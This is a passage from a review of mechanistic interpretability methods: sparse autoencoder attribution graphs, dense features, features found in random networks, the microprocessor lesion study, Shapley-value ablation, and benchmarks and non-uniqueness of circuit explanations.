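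*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) shows that such jumps are common. In five pairs of TopK autoencoders on successive layers of small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Li's method selects the active features again, whereas standard attribution graphs keep the original selection. In one pair, this reduced the median error in predicted coefficient changes from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where predicting no change scores 1.

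But the better coefficients gave worse predictions of the model's behaviour. Li wrote them into the model, kept the old reconstruction error, and measured the model's preference for the verb form that agrees with its subject. The predictions were off by 0.285 logits on average, compared with 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. If Li had also updated the error, its change would have cancelled most of the jump. This part of the error corrects for jumps that occur only in the autoencoder's description of the model, so it is neither noise nor missed computation.

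Li ran the behavioural test on one task and one pair of autoencoders. The jumps were also tiny in a pair without a TopK cutoff, whose coefficients rise smoothly from zero. Anthropic's transcoders use thresholds, so their graphs may have the same problem, but Li did not test them.

### Features that are active too often

Autoencoders are supposed to use each feature rarely, but some features are active on 10 to 50 percent of tokens. These dense features reflect something in the model's activations, though some researchers regard them as accidents of training and have tried to get rid of them. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) removed the directions that dense features occupy from the activations in a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned far fewer dense features, which did not happen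 when they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features.

Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. Coefficients can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two features to represent a quantity that can be either positive or negative. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues identified several roles:

| What the features follow | Main evidence | Role in predicting the next token |
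|---|---|---|
| Position in a sentence, paragraph or text | correlation with distance from the last boundary | computation, if later layers use it, for example to predict a full stop |
| The current topic | steering changes what the model writes about | probably computation |
| The first letter of the next token | direct effect on the logits | computation |
| Whether a word is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | these categories predict when the features are active | unclear without an intervention |
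| The model's confidence | ablation changes how spread out the probabilities are | depends on the task |
| The direction with the most variance | alignment with that direction | probably support, if massive activations produce it |

The confidence features lie partly along directions that the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero, so they have little direct effect on any token's logit. But they can lengthen the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling shrinks the logits. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88 percent of the probability. Halving both logits reduces this to 73 percent without changing their order. Ablating one pair of these features made the model more confident, and the effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling fixed. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found individual neurons that regulate confidence in this way.

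This adjustment makes no difference if the task is only to pick the most likely token. If the task is to give accurate probabilities, the features compute as long as their values reflect how uncertain the model should be. Their activity correlates strongly with the spread of the output probabilities, but this is weak evidence that they track uncertainty, because they help set that spread. Holding the features at their average would be more informative. If they carry information about uncertainty, the model should then become overconfident on hard predictions and underconfident on easy ones.

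Sun, Stolfo and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense features they found. They suspect some of the rest are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

### Interpretable features in random networks

Useful activity can end up in the error, but interpretable features can also come from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three kinds of random counterpart. One was the model before training. For the other two, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except in the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector for every token, even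 when a token repeated.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model generated a description of each feature from texts that activated it, then used the description to predict whether marked tokens in other texts activated the feature. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored near chance. Measures of reconstruction were also often similar. The trained and random versions of the smallest models were easier to tell apart.

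Language itself may explain much of this. Most words are rare, and even a random network turns each word into a characteristic pattern that an autoencoder can pick out. A feature that responds only to "cat" is easy to describe even though the network doesn't use it, much like unit C in the four-unit network, which holds an unused copy of the input.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we would expect if they became more abstract. In random models, they remained tied to one or a few tokens. Their results undermine the use of average interpretability scores as evidence of learned computation, but Heap and colleagues don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models. The results also don't undermine tests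 of the model's output, because a random network predicts text badly with or without the reconstruction.

Korznikov and colleagues put the randomness in the autoencoder instead. They kept the features' directions at or near random starting values, or fixed the weights that determine when each feature is active. On Gemma 2 2B, these restricted versions came close to fully trained ones:

| Measure | Restricted | Fully trained |
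|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing the model's knowledge | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The last row is the most worrying, because editing is an intervention and a test of it should be harder to pass by accident. But one of the restricted versions was less random than it sounds and could learn a good deal. It allowed each direction to move until its cosine similarity with its starting value fell to 0.8. A direction at that limit can have a similarity of 0.6 with a real feature, whereas two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

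Artificial data gives clearer evidence because the features that generated it are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated activations with 100 coordinates from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71 percent of the variance. One type, TopK, recovered 43 percent of the features, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them common ones. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the others recovered almost none.

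Training does improve reconstruction in other settings. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that trained autoencoders reconstructed vectors describing places on Earth better than every baseline, including one with fixed random directions. But autoencoders are trained to reconstruct their inputs, and the artificial data show that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features that produced them.

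## Testing the methods on a microprocessor and on networks with known circuits

Korznikov and colleagues could tell how many features their autoencoders had missed only because they had generated the data themselves. Methods for studying whole systems can be tested in the same way on a system that somebody already understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an Atari games console. Engineers had already photographed the chip under a microscope, mapped its wiring and simulated all 3,510 of its transistors, the tiny switches it computes with. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulated chip, treated each game as a behaviour, and analysed recordings of the chip's activity as they would recordings from a brain.

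### A transistor for Donkey Kong

They disabled each transistor in turn by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on. They counted a game as lost if the chip failed to draw the game's first frame.

| Games lost | Transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(These add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of the published counts must be slightly off.)

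Transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to describe the 186 transistors in the third row as transistors for Donkey Kong. The apparent specialisation comes from the choice of three programs. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses subtraction in its start-up code. Breaking the subtraction circuit would then stop Donkey Kong and spare the other two games, but it would also stop any tax program that subtracts.

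The other rows are also hard to interpret. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs probably include some that do arithmetic and some that distribute the clock signal, which keeps the chip's steps in time but carries no information about the game. The lesions don't distinguish this support from computation. Some of the 1,565 apparently idle transistors may matter only after the first frame. Others may be on most of the time, so forcing them on changes little.

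Recordings were misleading in other ways. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and found a few transistors whose firing depended strongly on the brightness of the latest pixel, much as a visual neuron's might, but they knew that none of their five examples was directly involved in setting the brightness. The average activity of neighbouring transistors had brain-like rhythms, which were by-products of the chip's work. They also tried Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps to predict another's future. It correctly detected the influence of the registers, which hold numbers, on the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

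Their last analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components. Some of these closely followed the clock, and one followed the signal that switches the chip between reading and writing memory. Both signals are real, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information. The clock is support for every game, yet it is among the easiest signals to find, as massive activations are in a language model.

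### Is the chip a fair test?

When Jonas presented the work at a workshop, some of the audience accused him of attacking a straw man, according to Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". Brains respond variably, have many redundant circuits and rewire themselves as they learn, and evolution shaped them, whereas a small team designed the chip. Jonas and Kording reply that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse, because it has one kind of transistor and no randomness, and experimenters can manipulate all of it. Redundancy doesn't help justify single lesions either, because it makes them less informative.

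Sejnowski's point about software is harder to answer. Donkey Kong and Pitfall differ in their programs, which the processor reads from memory, so no lesion to the processor could have located the difference. In a brain, as Sejnowski puts it, "the software is the hardware". Learning changes the circuits, so a part could serve only one behaviour. The chip experiment shows that a selective deficit doesn't prove specialisation, but it can't show how often neuroscientists have been wrong to infer it.

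Better tasks would also have helped. Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would be more informative if the chip repeated one mathematical operation at every step. If the chip only added, an experimenter could change the numbers, see which transistors responded, and soon distinguish the adder from the clock. But animals seldom do anything that requires only one operation, and Jonas and Kording doubt that neuroscientists can find many behaviours that isolate one.

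Later researchers followed their suggestion and used the chip to test new methods. *Learning domain-specific causal discovery from time series* (2022) counts only about 300 causal links among 36,000 pairs of transistors during a short stretch of activity. A method that wrongly flagged 1 percent of the unconnected pairs would therefore report more false links than there are real ones.

### Knocking out combinations

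Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, partly blame the practice of removing one element at a time. They evolved a small network to play Space Invaders, and it averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and about 1,650 for a person. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself lowered the score more than cutting any other single connection.

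An example in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows how removing two units can do less harm than removing one. Three units each copy an input x between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing the first unit leaves −x + x, or zero, but removing the second as well restores the output to x. Neuroscientists call a similar phenomenon the Sprague effect, in which a second brain lesion partly or completely reverses the deficit from the first.

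To take combinations into account, Fakhar and Hilgetag used the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a group's earnings fairly among its members. Imagine switching on a network's units one by one. A unit's Shapley value is the change in the output when that unit joins, averaged over every possible order:

φ(i) = average of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of units already on when unit i joins, and v(S) is the output with only those units working. Take two networks from earlier, A1 OR A2, where both units copy x, and A × B, where A copies x and B is always 1. With x = 1 the outputs are:

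| Units working | A1 OR A2 | A × B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 1 | 0 |
| Second only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the OR network, A1 adds 1 to the output if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is ½. A2's is also ½, although removing either unit alone changes nothing. In the other network, A adds nothing if it joins first and 1 if it joins second, so A and B also get ½ each. Removing one unit at a time would have credited each of them with the whole output. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the outputs of the full and empty networks, a difference of 1 in both networks here.

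However, the averages are the same for two spare copies as for two parts that can't work without each other, although the rows of the table differ between these cases. A, which computes, also has the same average as B, which supports. Telling A from B still requires an intervention that changes what a unit signals, such as patching.

In the Space Invaders network, neuron 0 had the largest Shapley value, even though removing it alone had seemed harmless. Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single lesions gave a biased picture. But Shapley values average over networks in which, typically, half the other units are missing. A unit can have a high value because it matters in badly damaged networks, while an experimenter may want to know how much it matters in the intact one.

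### Activity and contribution

Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, extended the method to outputs that change over time, giving each unit a separate value at every moment. They began with 30 waves feeding into one artificial neuron. If the neuron only added the waves, each wave's contribution was the wave itself. If it then passed the sum through the squashing function tanh, each contribution also depended on the other waves. For example, two inputs of 1 give tanh(2), or 0.96. Whichever input is added first raises the output by 0.76, and the other raises it by 0.20. Each input's contribution is the average of the two, 0.48, which is less than half its own activity.

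They then trained a recurrent network of 36 units to continue a chaotic signal. The correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and absent for the rest. The activity of unit 32 stayed between −0.0003 and 0.007, yet its contribution was large. An experimenter recording from this network would probably have ignored this unit.

Part of the mismatch arises because the output layer multiplies each unit's activity by a weight. The unit with the largest weight contributed a great deal despite its fairly quiet activity. The rest arises because removing some units changes how the others behave. The network also takes its own output as input, so a small early change can disrupt everything that follows, and a unit's contribution includes those effects. Training changed only the output weights and left the connections among the 36 units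 at their random starting values, so activity may be a better guide in networks where training changes all the connections. Even so, the experiment is a clear counterexample to the assumption that a part matters in proportion to how active it is.

### Networks built around a circuit

Full access to a network doesn't reveal which circuit is the right answer. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, therefore trained 86 small transformers to contain circuits they had chosen in advance. Most of the circuits came from short programs that a tool called Tracr can translate directly into a transformer's weights. Tracr's own transformers are unrealistic, because most of their weights are zero, so Gupta and colleagues used them as templates for new networks. They trained each new network towards three goals:

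1. It should give the right output.
2. If a part in the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output should change just as it does when the matching variable in the template receives its value from that input.
3. If a part outside the circuit receives its activation from another input, the output should stay the same.

The third goal was new. Without it, the networks passed the second test but also did some of the computation in parts that were supposed to be idle.

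Swapping activations between inputs changes only what differs between them, so a part outside the circuit can still supply a constant, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. Under mean ablation, only parts in the circuit mattered, but under zero ablation some parts outside it did too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation is unreliable. A third possibility is that these outside parts are support, like unit B, in which case the known circuit lists the parts that compute but not everything the network needs.

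Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare methods for finding circuits. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random connection from the true circuit above a random one from outside it, so guessing would score 0.5. The best methods were ACDC and edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). ACDC intervenes on connections and keeps those that affect the output. EAP-IG estimates the effect of patching each connection from how steeply the output changes at several steps between two inputs. Plain edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single step, did poorly.

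Gupta and colleagues think a method that fails on such simple networks will also fail on large models. That may be too pessimistic about plain EAP. They noticed that small changes inside their networks changed the output very little, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Such a weak response would handicap any method that relies on how steeply the output changes. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds eight networks to the collection, but states that no established method is known for obtaining a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer.

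### Scoring circuits without an answer key

For ordinary language models, researchers instead score how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, define a circuit's faithfulness as

f = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where m is the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a contrasting prompt. Everything outside the circuit takes its activations from the contrasting prompt, and m(nothing) is the result when the whole model does. If m is 4 for the model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, f is 6/8, or 0.75.

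A circuit for the name task that leaves out the negative name movers may favour the right name more strongly than the model does, which puts f above 1. Whether that is good depends on the purpose, so the benchmark has two scores. Both use circuits of many sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections upwards. The circuit performance ratio is the area under f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance is the area between f and 1, and lower is better.

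The tasks are the name task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions, on GPT-2 Small and three newer models with up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues also trained one network with a known circuit for the name task. Some of their results on that task are:

| Method | Known circuit: ranking of connections (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5: distance (lower is better) |
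|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP-IG, steps between inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps between activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

EAP-IG with steps between inputs did best on average over all tasks and both scores. Patching each connection measures exactly the effect that EAP-IG estimates, yet it did worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for patching because it is slow, and they point out that the effects of individual connections may not predict the effect of removing many together. Information flow routes, which compare vectors without intervening, ranked the connections of the known circuit as well as one version of EAP-IG did but were hardly better than random on Qwen. This is weak evidence because the comparison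 included only one known circuit, but it suggests that doing well at finding the right connections is different from doing well at reproducing the behaviour.

A second track tests whether methods can find a particular variable. In one test, a model adds 17 and 25 while researchers replace the activity thought to represent the carried 1 with the corresponding activity from 30 + 47, where nothing is carried. If they have found the variable, the model should answer 32. For multiple-choice questions, the best method was distributed alignment search, which uses the hypothesised algorithm to find directions in a model's activations. For the carried digit, no method got the expected answer more than 65 percent of the time, even at the best layer. This also casts doubt on the hypothesis that these models add as schoolchildren do. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.

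*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the same benchmark. Averaging several methods raised the performance ratio for GPT-2 on the name task from 1.85 to 2.43. Averaged over all sizes, such circuits favour the right name far more strongly than the model does, so a record score doesn't mean that they describe the model better. Another team discarded connections that helped in some samples and hurt in others. This gave good distance scores in most cases, but a poor one on multiple-choice questions in Llama. No method won overall. In the second track, nonlinear maps improved the results, though Arad and colleagues warn that flexible maps can find variables a model doesn't have, as they do in untrained networks. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) still uses both circuit scores.

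### When the score favours the worse circuit

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether the more faithful of two same-sized circuits is also the better one. They measured faithfulness by how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's. They judged most circuits by how often the circuit's answers matched the model's on new prompts, with all activations outside the circuit resampled. Among circuits from four discovery methods, the more faithful circuit was worse in 13.2 to 24.4 percent of pairs.

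The choice of ablation made a large difference. Geng and colleagues took a published circuit for completing a year so that it comes later than another, and made variants by replacing some of its connections with others from outside it. When they scored these variants with zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit was wrong in 53.4 percent of pairs, and the wrongly chosen circuits scored 25.5 percentage points lower on average. They attribute the errors to the replaced signals, which also change the inputs of the remaining parts. Restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of 100 wrong choices, though they selected these cases rather than drawing them at random.

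Their measure also relies on replaced signals, so it can't show which circuit the intact model uses. Some disagreement is inevitable, because a circuit can match a model's probabilities closely and still choose a different answer in a few cases where the top answers are nearly tied. But the results from networks with known circuits are harder to dismiss. In one of these networks, zero ablation ranked the true circuit and an altered one in the wrong order in 71.7 percent of comparisons.

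### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one circuit may get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute whether two bits differ. The network was small enough that they could list every circuit in it and run each one alone, and 85 of them gave the correct answer for every input.

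They then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. For example, a neuron whose activation is the sum of the two bits can have the value 0, 1 or 2. It is an OR gate if only 0 counts as "off", and an AND gate if only 2 counts as "on". Each gate has to follow from the gates before it, so the later neurons rule out some of these readings, but usually not all. On average, 536 readings fitted each circuit, for a total of about 45,500.

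Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network was no better. More than one algorithm can tell whether two bits differ. One checks that at least one bit is 1 but not both, and another checks whether the first is 1 and the second 0, or the reverse. Méloux and colleagues tested one pair of candidate algorithms by swapping activations between inputs. They found 159 ways of matching the algorithms to the network's neurons that passed every test, including matches for both algorithms.

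Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. If a circuit works, the same circuit with a harmless extra connection works too, and Méloux and colleagues count both. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, under which non-uniqueness is strong only if two faithful circuits share few connections. But preferring the smallest circuit doesn't always leave only one. In the OR network, A1 alone and A2 alone are equally small and equally faithful, and they don't overlap.

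*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses the same OR network and shows that forcing single units to chosen values restores a unique answer. If x is 0 and an experimenter forces A2 to 1, the model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only A1 predicts 0. Only the circuit with both units gets every such case right. So some of the extra explanations pass because the usual tests are too easy, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that many published circuits fail stricter tests. It adds that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen parts, which lets a circuit use connections that the discovery method never identified.

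### What a claim to have found the mechanism needs

It isn't yet clear how far the problem extends to large language models, where nobody can list every circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) often found alternative circuits in real models when the model had low confidence in its answer, and found them less often when confidence was high. Circuits that look different may also implement the same computation, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found in work cited by *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026). But when *Explanation Multiplicity* varied seven defensible choices of method, the resulting circuits were not interchangeable.

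A circuit that passes a faithfulness test is therefore one of an unknown number of candidates for the mechanism. Papers that claim to have found the mechanism would be more convincing if they reported a search for other circuits that pass the test but overlap little with the first, and then an intervention for which the circuits predict different results. Few papers do this, partly because failing to find another circuit in a large model is weak evidence that none exists.

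Rival circuit explanations of a network often imply different results for interventions nobody has tried. An engineer who accepted A1 as the whole mechanism of the OR network might remove it to stop the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue through A2. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that uniqueness doesn't matter as long as an explanation helps people predict or control a network. That view fits the two formulations of classical mechanics that physicists use, which posit different underlying quantities but predict the same results.
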